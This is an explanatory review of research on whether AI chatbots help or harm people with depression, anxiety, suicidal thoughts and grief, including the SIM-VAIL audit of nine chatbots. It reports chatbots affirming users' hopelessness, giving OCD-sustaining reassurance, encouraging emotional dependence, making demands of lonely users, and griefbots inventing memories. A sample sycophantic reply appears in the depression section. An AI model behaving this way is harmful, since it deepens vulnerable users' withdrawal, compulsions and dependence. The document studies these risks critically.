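Earlier reviews also suggest a benefit, but with even more uncertainty. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 trials and found an average effect of 0.30, only just statistically distinguishable from zero. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.85, a considerable harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. The trials had little in common, which partly explains the wide range and makes the average hard to apply to any particular person. One trial measured the anxiety of Chinese students taking an English-speaking course,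 and another gave older patients ChatGPT's answers to their questions before knee surgery.

Researchers disagree about whether generative chatbots do better than scripted (rule-based) ones. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a small, significant effect on depression for rule-based chatbots (0.27) and a larger but non-significant one for those using language models (0.41, with an interval from −0.73 to 1.55). The interval is that wide mostly because there were so few studies, so the result does not show that rule-based chatbots work better. Du and colleagues left out studies of people at risk of suicide, so their estimates do not apply to those people. The lead author works for a technology company.

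Reviews that mix old and new chatbots help explain the puzzle about anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and almost no effect on anxiety across eight. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in university students, reports a reduction in anxiety of 0.44 compared with no treatment or very light treatment. Two trials that compared a chatbot with another conversational program found no reliable extra benefit for depression or anxiety. Much of a chatbot's benefit may therefore come from having something to talk to, whatever the technology.

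*The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* reviewed 15 trials and found larger effects in the better-conducted ones. Poor methods therefore may not explain the whole benefit, because if they did, we would expect the better trials to show smaller effects.

### Where the 16% figure comes from

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) states that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on language models "have undergone rigorous clinical efficacy testing", a figure that other critics of therapy chatbots often quote. The paper credits it to a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues.

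That review sorted 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 by how far the testing had gone. Some studies checked only whether the software worked as designed, and others were small pilots to see whether people would use it. The most advanced studies tested clinical efficacy by measuring whether symptoms fell. Of the studies of chatbots based on language models, 16% tested clinical efficacy and 77% were still in early validation.

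The 16% is a share of published studies, but the later wording presents it as a share of interventions. If ten teams study the same chatbot and only one measures symptoms, 10% of the studies have tested efficacy, even though the only chatbot involved has been tested. The later wording also adds the word "rigorous", but a study can measure symptoms without a good comparison group. The count stops in 2024, before the Therabot, Kai and ChatMind results came out. It fairly describes a young field at that date, but it is a poor guide to how many products on sale in late 2026 have evidence behind them.

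### How a chatbot might help

Researchers usually cite availability first when explaining why a chatbot might help. In a trial of Therabot, users wrote to the chatbot more at difficult times, such as the middle of the night, when a weekly therapist is unavailable. The trial did not test whether these conversations helped more than those at other times.

People may also tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person. Kuta and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer feared evaluation less, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a human was operating it. Similarly, a third of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents turned to AI in a crisis because they feared being judged. The value of this disclosure depends on how the chatbot responds.

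The best-supported explanation is practice. CBT relies on exercises between sessions, and many patients never do them. In exposure therapy, for example, someone with social anxiety enters situations they dread, in planned steps, until the fear weakens. Michael Heinz, the Therabot trial's first author, imagines a chatbot that accompanies the patient and guides them through each exercise. But a patient who relies on the chatbot for comfort may not learn that the fear passes without it.

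A Swedish study offers some support for giving AI a limited role of this kind. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes an internet-based CBT course for social anxiety in which either a person or an AI gave participants feedback. Participants expected to improve more with a human therapist, but their anxiety fell almost as much with AI. Internet CBT for social anxiety already has good evidence behind it. The study therefore suggests that AI can take over some of the support around a proven treatment, but it didn't test whether AI can devise the treatment as it goes along.

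A chatbot could also prepare someone to talk to another person, as Ajmani and colleagues recommend, for instance by rehearsing a conversation with a parent. This is perhaps the most appealing of these ideas and the one with the least trial evidence.

Some researchers think chatbots help partly because users form a bond with them. In the Kai trial, students who found the chatbot warmer and more professional used it more, and those who used it more improved more. But students who were already feeling better may have found it easier to keep using Kai and to think well of it. The meta-analysis that Yesil summarises found that users bonded no more strongly with generative chatbots than with other conversational programs.

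### What Replika users said

The claim that chatbots prevent suicide comes in large part from a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, by Maples, Cerit and colleagues, reports that 30 of them (3%) wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that the chatbot had "almost certainly" been "solely responsible" for their survival on at least one occasion, according to 404 Media.

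There is no reason to doubt that these thirty people were sincere. They brought this up without being asked, so others may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. But the 3% is a share of all the students surveyed, and nobody knows how many of them had ever been close to an attempt, so it can't be read as a success rate. Some of the thirty might have survived without Replika, and they have no way of knowing. A survey of current users also misses anyone who died or who left the app because it made them feel worse.

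The respondents were lonelier than most students, and it is unclear whether loneliness led them to Replika. Some complained of becoming dependent on the app or of disturbing content, according to PsyPost's *Can AI offer hope for loneliness and suicide mitigation among students*. Maples was also the chief executive of an educational AI company. The survey gave researchers a good reason to run a trial, but it cannot replace one. It records how some people experienced an early companion chatbot, whose language model is now several generations old.

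### From a supervised trial to a crisis at night

People who turn to a general-purpose chatbot with thoughts of suicide differ from the participants in these trials. They may be much more unwell than a student with mild distress, nobody has screened them, and usually nobody will read the conversation the next day. In the Therabot trial, staff had to be ready to act. Heinz said afterwards that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health, and Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the team's warning that, without a clinician's oversight, such systems can endanger users in a crisis.

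Kai has similar backing. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, it alerts the support team when it detects acute distress or risk, so that a person can step in. The trial therefore tested a chatbot backed by people, and its results may not hold for the chatbot alone. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* found that only 18% of the studies it covered had a protocol for detecting risk.

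The trials are also too small to rule out rare harms. None of Kai's 336 users had a serious adverse event. When no events occur among *n* people, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.9% here. That would allow for up to 9,000 serious events among a million similar users, though the real number may be far lower.

The PHQ-9 measures depression symptoms over the past two weeks, while the most dangerous states can come and go in an afternoon. A four-point drop over two months is useful to someone with depression, but it is very weak evidence about whether a particular conversation makes the next hour safer. Researchers can measure suicidal behaviour directly, as they did in the jail trial of safety planning. A similar chatbot trial would need clinicians standing by throughout, so it would still not show how people fare when they use the chatbot alone.

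## How can a chatbot make depression or anxiety worse?

A chatbot can do harm even when its replies are not cruel or obviously dangerous. Depression and anxiety persist partly because of what people do for relief, such as staying at home or repeatedly asking for reassurance, and a chatbot that agrees and comforts can make these habits easier to keep up. Researchers have shown that chatbots sometimes reply in ways that would encourage these habits, but it is much less certain that users become more ill as a result. Studies of real people have found small effects or none, and most cannot show whether chatbot use worsens symptoms or worse symptoms lead people to use chatbots.

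### Depression: agreement, rumination and withdrawal

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, describe a feedback loop that could develop between a depressed person and a chatbot. The user expresses hopelessness or self-blame, and the chatbot affirms this view or treats withdrawing from other people as understandable. The user feels "seen" but withdraws further. The chatbot continues to validate their resignation, and the hopelessness and withdrawal become more fixed.

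A chatbot can make depression worse by reinforcing withdrawal. Someone who cancels dinner with a friend gets quick relief from an effort that felt unbearable, so cancelling becomes more tempting next time. But they also miss the dinner, which might have lifted their mood or shown them that the friend wanted to see them. Therapists often treat depression by encouraging patients to do things before they feel like doing them. Spending an hour telling a chatbot why the dinner would have gone badly can instead make it harder to stop withdrawing, even if the replies are kind.

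Such an hour may also be spent ruminating. Psychologists call it co-rumination when two people discuss problems at length, speculate about them and dwell on bad feelings. *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* (Denson, Moulds and Grisham, 2026) describes this as a paradox, because it can bring people closer while worsening their mood. In *Co-Rumination with Peers Predicts Risk for Depression in Offspring*, young people whose mothers had a history of depression were at greater risk of becoming depressed themselves if they co-ruminated more with friends. Few participants became depressed, so the estimates are imprecise.

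Applying these findings to chatbots is a reasonable inference. A friend eventually gets tired, changes the subject or brings up their own problem, but a chatbot does none of these unprompted. Co-rumination between friends at least strengthens their friendship, which may protect them later.

A chatbot can be kind to a depressed user without agreeing with their negative beliefs about themselves. Suppose someone who has been depressed for months writes, "I cancelled on my sister again. I just bring everyone down, so it's better if I stay away." An agreeable chatbot might answer, "That makes sense. You know your limits, and it's thoughtful of you to give her some space." The reply is warm, but it accepts that the user brings everyone down and presents the cancellation as a kindness, which gives the user a reason to cancel again.

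A better answer would be, "That sounds painful, especially with someone you care about. I don't know that she's better off without you there, and depression can make that feel certain when it isn't. Could you send her a short message tonight, even just to say it's been a hard week? And when you say it's better if you stay away, are you having any thoughts of suicide?" This reply acknowledges the feeling, treats the belief as uncertain and suggests a small way to reach out. It asks about suicide because feeling like a burden is one of the signs clinicians listen for.

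### Anxiety and OCD: reassurance on demand

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts and try to relieve the distress with repeated acts such as washing, checking or asking for reassurance. Someone who fears catching a disease from a door handle asks a chatbot whether that is possible, reads that it is extremely unlikely and feels better. Soon they wonder whether a small cut on their finger would change the answer, so they ask again. Because asking brings relief, they keep doing it and never find out that the fear would have faded without an answer.

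Exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, interrupts this cycle. The patient touches the door handle and then neither washes nor asks for reassurance. They expect a catastrophe, and when it does not come, they learn from the mismatch that the situation is safe. To learn this, they have to stay uncertain long enough to notice what happens.

*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) argues that chatbots can remove the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that this learning requires. How much reassurance interferes depends on how quickly the answer comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how easy it is to ask, and how many times the person can ask before being refused. A husband woken at 2am answers slowly and vaguely and gets increasingly annoyed,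 whereas a chatbot answers within seconds and lets the user rephrase the question or regenerate the reply until it matches the doubt exactly.

A therapist treating OCD may also ask a patient's relatives to stop answering ritual questions, and patients often do worse when relatives keep answering. A chatbot does not reliably recognise that its reassurance has become part of the disorder, and the therapist may not know that the patient is using one. Zaboski and colleagues point out that secret chatbot use could also distort trials of OCD treatment, because researchers might blame the therapy for a failure that happened because patients were undoing each exercise at home.

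This account is still a hypothesis. Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn from exposure. If they are right, a chatbot that hedges its answers should do less damage than one that sounds certain. They propose experiments that vary the speed and certainty of the answers while keeping the source the same, to test whether those properties matter or whether the effect is specific to AI.

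*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a patient who seems to have been caught in such a loop. "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression, began using ChatGPT in 2024 after her boss recommended it for writing to customers. Over two years she came to use it whenever she felt uncertain. She asked whether an email sounded aggressive, changed it and asked again. She uploaded conversations with a new partner to find out whether he was losing interest, and asked it to predict whether graduate schools would accept her. The predictions upset her, but she had trouble stopping.

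Hailey knew that chatbots tend to flatter and told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. This raised a new doubt, and she began asking whether it was "just saying that". She found a reply more credible when it opened with a warning that it would be hard to read, but she still looked for confirmation. She turned to ChatGPT several times a day during a breakup or a round of applications, but could go days without it in calmer periods.

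Hailey had once written essays easily but now stared at the screen, though she decided in therapy that she had lost confidence rather than ability. A single case cannot establish that ChatGPT caused her loss of confidence. She had doubted her own judgement and sought reassurance from other people long before she used AI, and Armstrong relied on her account and on clinical observation, without standard measures. The case suggests that asking a chatbot to be blunt may not help someone whose problem is a need for reassurance.

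### Withdrawal from people and emotional dependence

A chatbot may appeal most to people who find other people frightening. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* points out that it is available, doesn't judge them and lets them set the pace. But if they talk to it instead of going out, they lose a chance to practise facing what they fear. Other people may then seem more frightening, which makes the chatbot more attractive.

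Dependence can also grow within the conversation. Weilnhammer and colleagues give the example of a user who fears abandonment and asks whether the chatbot cares about them. The chatbot replies with strong affection or hints that their bond is exclusive, and the user then relies on it more and needs reassurance more often. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, the researcher Yutong Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", which relieves loneliness for a while without meeting a person's long-term needs.

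*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of forum posts in which users of the companion chatbot Replika said it expressed intense needs and made demands of them. A lonely person could come to feel guilty about logging off. The review also cites interviews with 58 users of another companion chatbot, Soulmate, after it shut down. They compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

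Attachment to a chatbot is not always harmful, and some users value it. No one has a sound way to measure when it has become an illness. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 users that classed 76% as lightly to moderately dependent, but many such questionnaires adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinicians' assessments. Some also fail to distinguish a person who needs a chatbot for comfort from one who needs it for work.

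### SIM-VAIL: 810 simulated conversations

Weilnhammer and colleagues built SIM-VAIL to test whether chatbots give replies that could drive these loops (*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). In each test, one language model plays a troubled user, the chatbot replies, and another language model scores the conversation.

The researchers gave each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment (here, a strong fear of abandonment). They paired each vulnerability with each of six intents, producing 30 profiles. The user might want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve something risky, offer reassurance or an excuse to avoid things, become someone to depend on, agree that symptoms are trivial, or treat suffering as admirable. Each profile had three conversations with each of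 nine chatbots, for a total of 810.

Every profile came with written instructions for the model playing the user. For example, a user with depression who wanted to avoid things had been cancelling plans and skipping therapy, and repeatedly asked whether it was all right to take a break from treatment or other people. The model had to steer the conversation towards its goal without stating it, and could never ask for methods of self-harm. The chatbots therefore received ordinary-sounding messages rather than requests they would be expected to refuse.

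Conversations ran for up to ten turns, each with one message and one reply. The judge scored every turn, and each conversation as a whole, from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of mental health risk chosen by three psychiatrists on the team. These included sycophancy, support for distorted beliefs, encouragement of dependence and poor responses to suicidal signs. Dismissing or shaming the user also counted as a risk, so a chatbot could not do well just by being cold. The main results use a broad score for "concerning behaviour".

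Scores from two judge models made by different companies matched closely, with a correlation of 0.9. The researchers also asked 27 clinicians, nearly all in the United Kingdom, to rate how realistic the user's message was and how concerning the reply was in a sample of 488 exchanges. The University of Oxford reports substantial agreement between the clinicians and the automated scores. Only 11 clinicians disclosed a specialty, and most of those were family doctors or general doctors. The clinicians typically rated 16 exchanges each, so most exchanges can have had only one human rater.

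The chatbots gave some concerning replies to nearly every simulated user profile. Scores for concerning replies were highest for users with psychosis or mania, whose delusions raise separate problems, intermediate for those with depression or insecure attachment, and lowest for those with OCD. Users who wanted their suffering admired or wanted to depend on the chatbot received worse replies than those who wanted reassurance. Some combinations of these traits led to especially bad replies. For example, when depressed users romanticised their pain, the chatbots became more likely to encourage self-harm or fail to respond to it properly.

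The low scores for OCD may understate the risk. The clinicians' instructions included an example of a safe reply that tells a person with frightening intrusive thoughts that their distress suggests they would not act on them. This is accurate and may help greatly the first time, but by the tenth time in an evening it has become the reassurance that keeps OCD going. A clinician who sees only one exchange cannot tell whether the reply is helping or feeding the disorder. The automated judge saw whole conversations, but these had only ten turns, which is very short compared with two years of asking for reassurance.

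The type of harm also varied with the user. Conversations with depressed, obsessive or insecurely attached users more often involved dependence, avoidance and reassurance, while those with manic or psychotic users more often involved stigma or encouragement to harm others. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one kind of harm could increase another. For instance, training a chatbot to stop comforting people might make it dismissive.

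Concerning chatbot behaviour increased as conversations went on, gradually for depression and OCD and more steeply for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout. Others deteriorated slowly, went wrong early and stayed that way, or went wrong and then recovered. A test that scores only the first reply would miss many that deteriorate slowly. When the researchers replaced one concerning reply early in a conversation, later exchanges became safer. The improvement lasted for five more turns, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

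Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the simulated users, which might have affected its score. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the ranking is a poor guide to the models people use now.

SIM-VAIL tests only the chatbot's half of the loop, because its simulated users have no mood that can worsen. These users also had instructions to keep pushing, which may explain part of the rise in risk over a conversation. The University of Oxford cautions that the results do not estimate how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. But they do show that several widely used chatbots could give the replies that these loops depend on.

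### Frequent use and depressive symptoms

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, January 2026) is the largest survey on the subject. In spring 2025, 20,847 American adults reported how often they used AI and completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. About one in ten used AI every day, and 32.0% of these daily users had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had about 30% higher odds of such symptoms.

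People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it, well below the five-point change that clinicians consider meaningful. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than non-users. If each additional session did further harm, we would expect them to score higher than the once-a-day group. The link with depression was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among younger or older adults, and it appeared for personal use but not for work or school use.

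Perlis and colleagues did not ask whether people confided in AI, so personal use could mean discussing a divorce or planning a holiday. Their findings are consistent with AI worsening depression, but Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that two other explanations fit equally well.

The link between chatbot use and depression could reflect reverse causation, in which depression leads people to use AI. A depressed person who cannot sleep, has stopped seeing friends and struggles to write an email has several reasons to open a chatbot. A survey taken at one moment would show the same link whether the depression or the chatbot use came first.

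The other is confounding, in which something else causes both the AI use and the depression. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's mood, but half of people who have recently gone through a divorce or bereavement are depressed, compared with a fifth of everyone else. If 40% of daily AI users have had such a loss, but only 20% of other people have, then 32% of daily users will be depressed, compared with 26% of other people. These invented figures reproduce the gap in the survey almost exactly. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured, but Perlis and colleagues could not rule out others, such as psychiatric illness that began before people started using AI.

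A survey of Chinese university students, *Beyond Frequency*, found no link between overall AI use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more. Students who used it for programming also had more symptoms, and that link was a little stronger than the one for companionship. Emotional loops are unlikely to explain the link with programming, but stress over coursework could.

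Surveys of companion chatbot users have the same problem. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes studied 404 regular users and found that how much people used the chatbots did not directly predict their loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), social network size and problematic use were better predictors.

### Following people over time

Researchers can learn more about whether distress or chatbot use came first by questioning the same people twice. Diel and colleagues cite a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The adolescents' wish to escape their problems helped explain the link. This supports the explanation that distress leads to chatbot dependence, at least for that age group and period.

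*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, gives some evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots and that doing so may make them lonelier. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated, but this finding depends on one question in an exploratory analysis. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly reduce their sense of connection.

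*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they treated them as companions and how much they disclosed to them. None of these initial measures directly predicted lower well-being a year later, after adjusting for earlier well-being and later use. However, heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those still using chatbots heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

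More intensive chatbot use had a tiny effect on well-being through lost human contact. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an average well-being loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, though the effect on a few people could be larger.

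The chatbot may not have caused even that loss. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they could not tell which changed first. Someone who became depressed during the year might have gone out less and used the chatbot more as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

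### What randomised experiments have found

Random assignment deals with both reverse causation and confounding, because chance determines which condition each participant is in. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the four-week ChatGPT experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned the 981 participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked.

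None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. This is fairly reassuring about brief personal conversations, since people assigned to have them were not measurably lonelier than the others at the end of the month. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse results on all four measures, but this may be because lonely people chose to talk for longer. People who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, also tended to become more dependent.

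Everyone in that experiment used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison with people who didn't use a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) made that comparison with 183 people. For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot did not significantly change their social health or relationships. A follow-up four weeks later, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

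These experiments count against the idea that a few weeks of moderate use harms most people socially. But depression or an anxiety disorder was not the main outcome in either experiment, and ten minutes a day is very different from hours of conversation every night for a year. Researchers could not ethically assign depressed people to such heavy use, but they could ask people who already use chatbots heavily to cut down, and randomly choose who does so first. Perlis and colleagues point to similar trials in which people temporarily gave up social media and their mood improved, but only very slightly.

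### Many proposed harms, few measured rates

Diel and colleagues' August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* covers 119 papers on how chatbots might harm mental health. It lists 22 types of harm, drawn from the 32 papers that discuss harms in general without new data. Some concern users directly, such as emotional dependence, manipulation and the reinforcement of suicidal thoughts. Others concern what chatbots produce, such as false information and sycophancy, or how companies run them, such as poor data security and sudden shutdowns.

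Thirteen of these papers mention data security, twelve mention false information and nine mention sycophancy. These counts don't measure how common or serious the harms are. Diel and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear how often these harms occur and how they affect users. They found no research that measured how sycophancy affects symptoms, although sycophancy is central to the proposed loop in depression.

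Other parts of the review contain more data, but much of it is about chatbots rather than people. Of 29 studies on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested how chatbots replied to prepared messages, and only two examined conversations with patients. Of 36 papers on dependence, 19 looked for correlations at a single point in time, one followed people over time, and one, the trial by Fang and colleagues, was an experiment. The strongest evidence in the review is for a different problem, that people do worse at thinking tasks after handing them over to a chatbot.

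The reviewers excluded research on benefits and did not grade the quality of individual studies, so the length of their list does not mean that chatbots do more harm than good. They found only one survey of how often regular users encounter harmful content, and it suggested that this is uncommon. Even an uncommon harm could affect many people, though, and experiments with a few hundred users would probably miss it.

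## Do chatbots help or hinder grieving?

Some bereaved people confide in an ordinary chatbot about their loss. Others talk to a griefbot, which imitates the person who died. And some people grieve for a chatbot itself after its company changes or withdraws it. Most of the mourners researchers have interviewed found their chatbot comforting, but these studies are small, and no published trial appears to have tested whether griefbots ease grief or prolong it.

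### Confiding in an ordinary chatbot

In *The "Conversation" about Loss*, an early study of mourners who use chatbots, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people, nine of them men, recruited through social media and online forums. Five talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, according to Undark (2024). The others used a chatbot in another role, mainly the companion chatbot Replika as a friend or partner.

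One widower made Replika his virtual girlfriend because he doubted that he could find another partner. He said he had been suicidal and believed the chatbot had saved his life. Its encouragement also gave him the confidence to visit his parents for coffee and later to eat in restaurants again, so in his case the chatbot seems to have helped him spend time with other people again. A man mourning his stepfather also found Replika supportive at first, but its replies later stopped making sense and it seemed angry with him, which frustrated him when he wanted to talk about his feelings.

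Most participants preferred a human therapist for advice on coping with grief. Like Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, they valued the chatbot for being available at night and not judging them.

A chatbot could also mistakenly treat ordinary grief as an illness. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, includes a case of uncomplicated bereavement. Grok 4.5 told the patient that grief has no fixed timeline, and Kimi K3 advised a clinician to look for risk factors such as a violent death or little social support. Another answer suggested therapy for complicated grief if the pain felt unmanageable. These are reasonable answers to a single question, but they don't show how a chatbot responds to someone who returns every night for months.

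### Making a griefbot

A griefbot starts with material the dead person left behind, such as messages, emails, social media posts and voice recordings. Someone with technical skills can train a language model on this material to imitate the person's phrasing. One software engineer in the study by Xygkou and colleagues trained a model on his conversations with his late father.

Using an existing chatbot is easier. The mourner describes the dead person's history, personality and way of speaking, and tells the chatbot to answer as that person. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 griefbot users in China, 20 of whom had used a general-purpose chatbot such as Doubao, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Some services can also imitate the person's voice from recordings.

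The model then generates each reply from the description, the conversation so far and the patterns it learned in training. If a reply sounds wrong, the user can correct it, as one woman did when she told her griefbot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

The description never covers a whole life, so the model invents plausible details to fill the gaps. One of Li and Lan's participants showed an old photograph to a griefbot of her grandmother. The bot replied that the day had been windy and that the participant had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The participant couldn't remember this and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

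Users also leave some memories out of what they tell a griefbot. One would not enter anything she considered a family disgrace, and another said she was gradually forgetting her father's stern side because she did not want him to be like that. The griefbot then repeats the memories they chose, which can strengthen those memories while the omitted ones fade.

Mourners seem to notice a wrong tone more readily than a wrong fact. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a man whose griefbot had his stepfather's background right but greeted him in a way his stepfather never would have. After that he "couldn't get back into it". An invented event in a convincing voice may therefore be harder to catch than a clumsy phrase, and it is more likely to alter what the mourner remembers.

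### Continuing bonds and avoidance

Many therapists once expected mourners to detach from the dead and move on. In 1996, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued that people commonly keep a bond with someone who has died, and that this can help them find meaning in the loss and reconnect with others. Some grief therapists ask patients to write letters to the dead person or imagine a conversation. If keeping a bond helps, a griefbot might help too, especially for someone who never got to apologise or say goodbye.

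Research on avoidance suggests that griefbots may hinder grieving. People with prolonged grief disorder often avoid reminders of the loss, and Licht-Handler, Lin and colleagues, in *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Interventions for Grief in China and Switzerland*, call avoidance a core topic in grief that goes wrong. A griefbot user can think about the person constantly while avoiding the fact that the person is dead. Nora Freya Lindemann's *The Ethics of ‘Deathbots’* (2022) discusses an imagined granddaughter who tells her grandmother's griefbot about her day every night. Lindemann calls this a "pseudo-bond" because the granddaughter comes to rely on the chatbot as her connection with her grandmother.

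In continuing bonds theory, too, mourners must accept that the physical relationship has ended, so the disagreement is about whether talking to a griefbot makes this easier or harder. Someone who uses a griefbot to say goodbye to her father is facing his death, but she may be putting that off if she chats to it every evening as though he had moved abroad.

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's dual process model describes healthy grieving as moving back and forth between confronting the loss and rebuilding a life. On this view, a griefbot would do harm if it kept someone from either task, for example by taking up evenings when they might have seen friends. Companies design griefbots for different purposes. Undark describes Seance AI as aiming at short-term closure and You, Only Virtual as offering lasting contact.

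### What griefbot users report

People often try a griefbot because they have unfinished business with the person who died. Xygkou and colleagues found that people were more inclined to talk to a simulation after a sudden death or a difficult relationship. One man who had never been close to his father used one to have the conversation they had not had, and found it "strangely therapeutic". In Li and Lan's study, a woman felt guilty for once thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dying. She felt the griefbot was forgiving her, although she knew it wasn't real.

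Manning and colleagues compared a chatbot that spoke as someone the participant had lost with a narrator chatbot that spoke about that person. Sixteen people each spent about 20 minutes with each version. An operator passed messages between the participant and GPT-4, and lightly edited the replies. Participants generally found the version that spoke as the dead person more vivid. One said it gave her the closure she needed, while another preferred the narrator because the imitation was "almost too real". Several people began addressing the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa". Labelling a chatbot as only a representation of the dead person may therefore do little to stop mourners from relating to it as that person.

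Participants in that study worried about overreliance on griefbots, but mostly for other people rather than themselves. One woman found the conversation meaningful but feared that her brother, who was still asking questions months after the death, could become addicted to looking for answers. The study provides little evidence about how often people become dependent, because each participant had only one session. It also provides little evidence about the first months of grief, because 13 of the 16 participants had been bereaved for at least two years.

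Li and Lan's participants had used griefbots for one month to two years, so their accounts are more informative about long use. One man showed his grandfather's griefbot new photographs of their village and felt as if his grandfather were still alive. A woman called hers "a crutch". Many knew that they might come to depend on their griefbots, and the bots' mistakes often reminded them that they were talking to a machine. Users will get fewer of these reminders as chatbots improve.

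Everyone in these studies was willing to use a griefbot, so the studies probably underrepresent people who disliked the idea or had been hurt by one. The interviews are good evidence that griefbots can comfort people, but comfort fits both theories, since avoidance also brings relief.

### Has any trial measured prolonged grief?

None of these user studies measured symptoms of prolonged grief or compared griefbot users with other mourners. HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026) describes a review of 169 randomised trials of help for bereaved people. The types of help it lists include psychotherapy, support groups, medication, self-help, writing, music and art, but not chatbots. Individual psychotherapy reduced symptoms of grief disorder, though many of the trials had a substantial risk of bias.

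Trials of other digital programmes show that researchers could measure how chatbots affect grief. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement*, Welzel, Pabst and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 177 people aged 60 or over with symptoms of prolonged grief to a self-help course or an active alternative. *Effects and User-Reported Experiences of a Self-Management Mobile Health App* reports a trial that tracked prolonged grief in adolescents for a year. Licht-Handler and colleagues cite a Swedish app for bereaved parents that reduced symptoms slightly. These programmes teach people about grief or guide them through exercises, so their results do not apply to a chatbot that simulates a dead parent.

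A trial planned at Peking University will test whether AI feedback on writing about a loss affects prolonged grief, according to Tundra Space's *AI-GF-GNW on Prolonged Grief Reactions* (2026), a copy of the trial's registry entry. The researchers plan to enrol 126 bereaved people aged 10 to 19 with symptoms below the threshold for a diagnosis. All will write about their loss in three sessions over six days. One group will follow set themes and receive a reply from a language model, another will follow the same themes without a reply, and a third will write freely. Comparing the first two groups should isolate the effect of the AI's feedback. But participants cannot chat with the model, and it will not imitate the dead. The trial is due to finish in May 2027.

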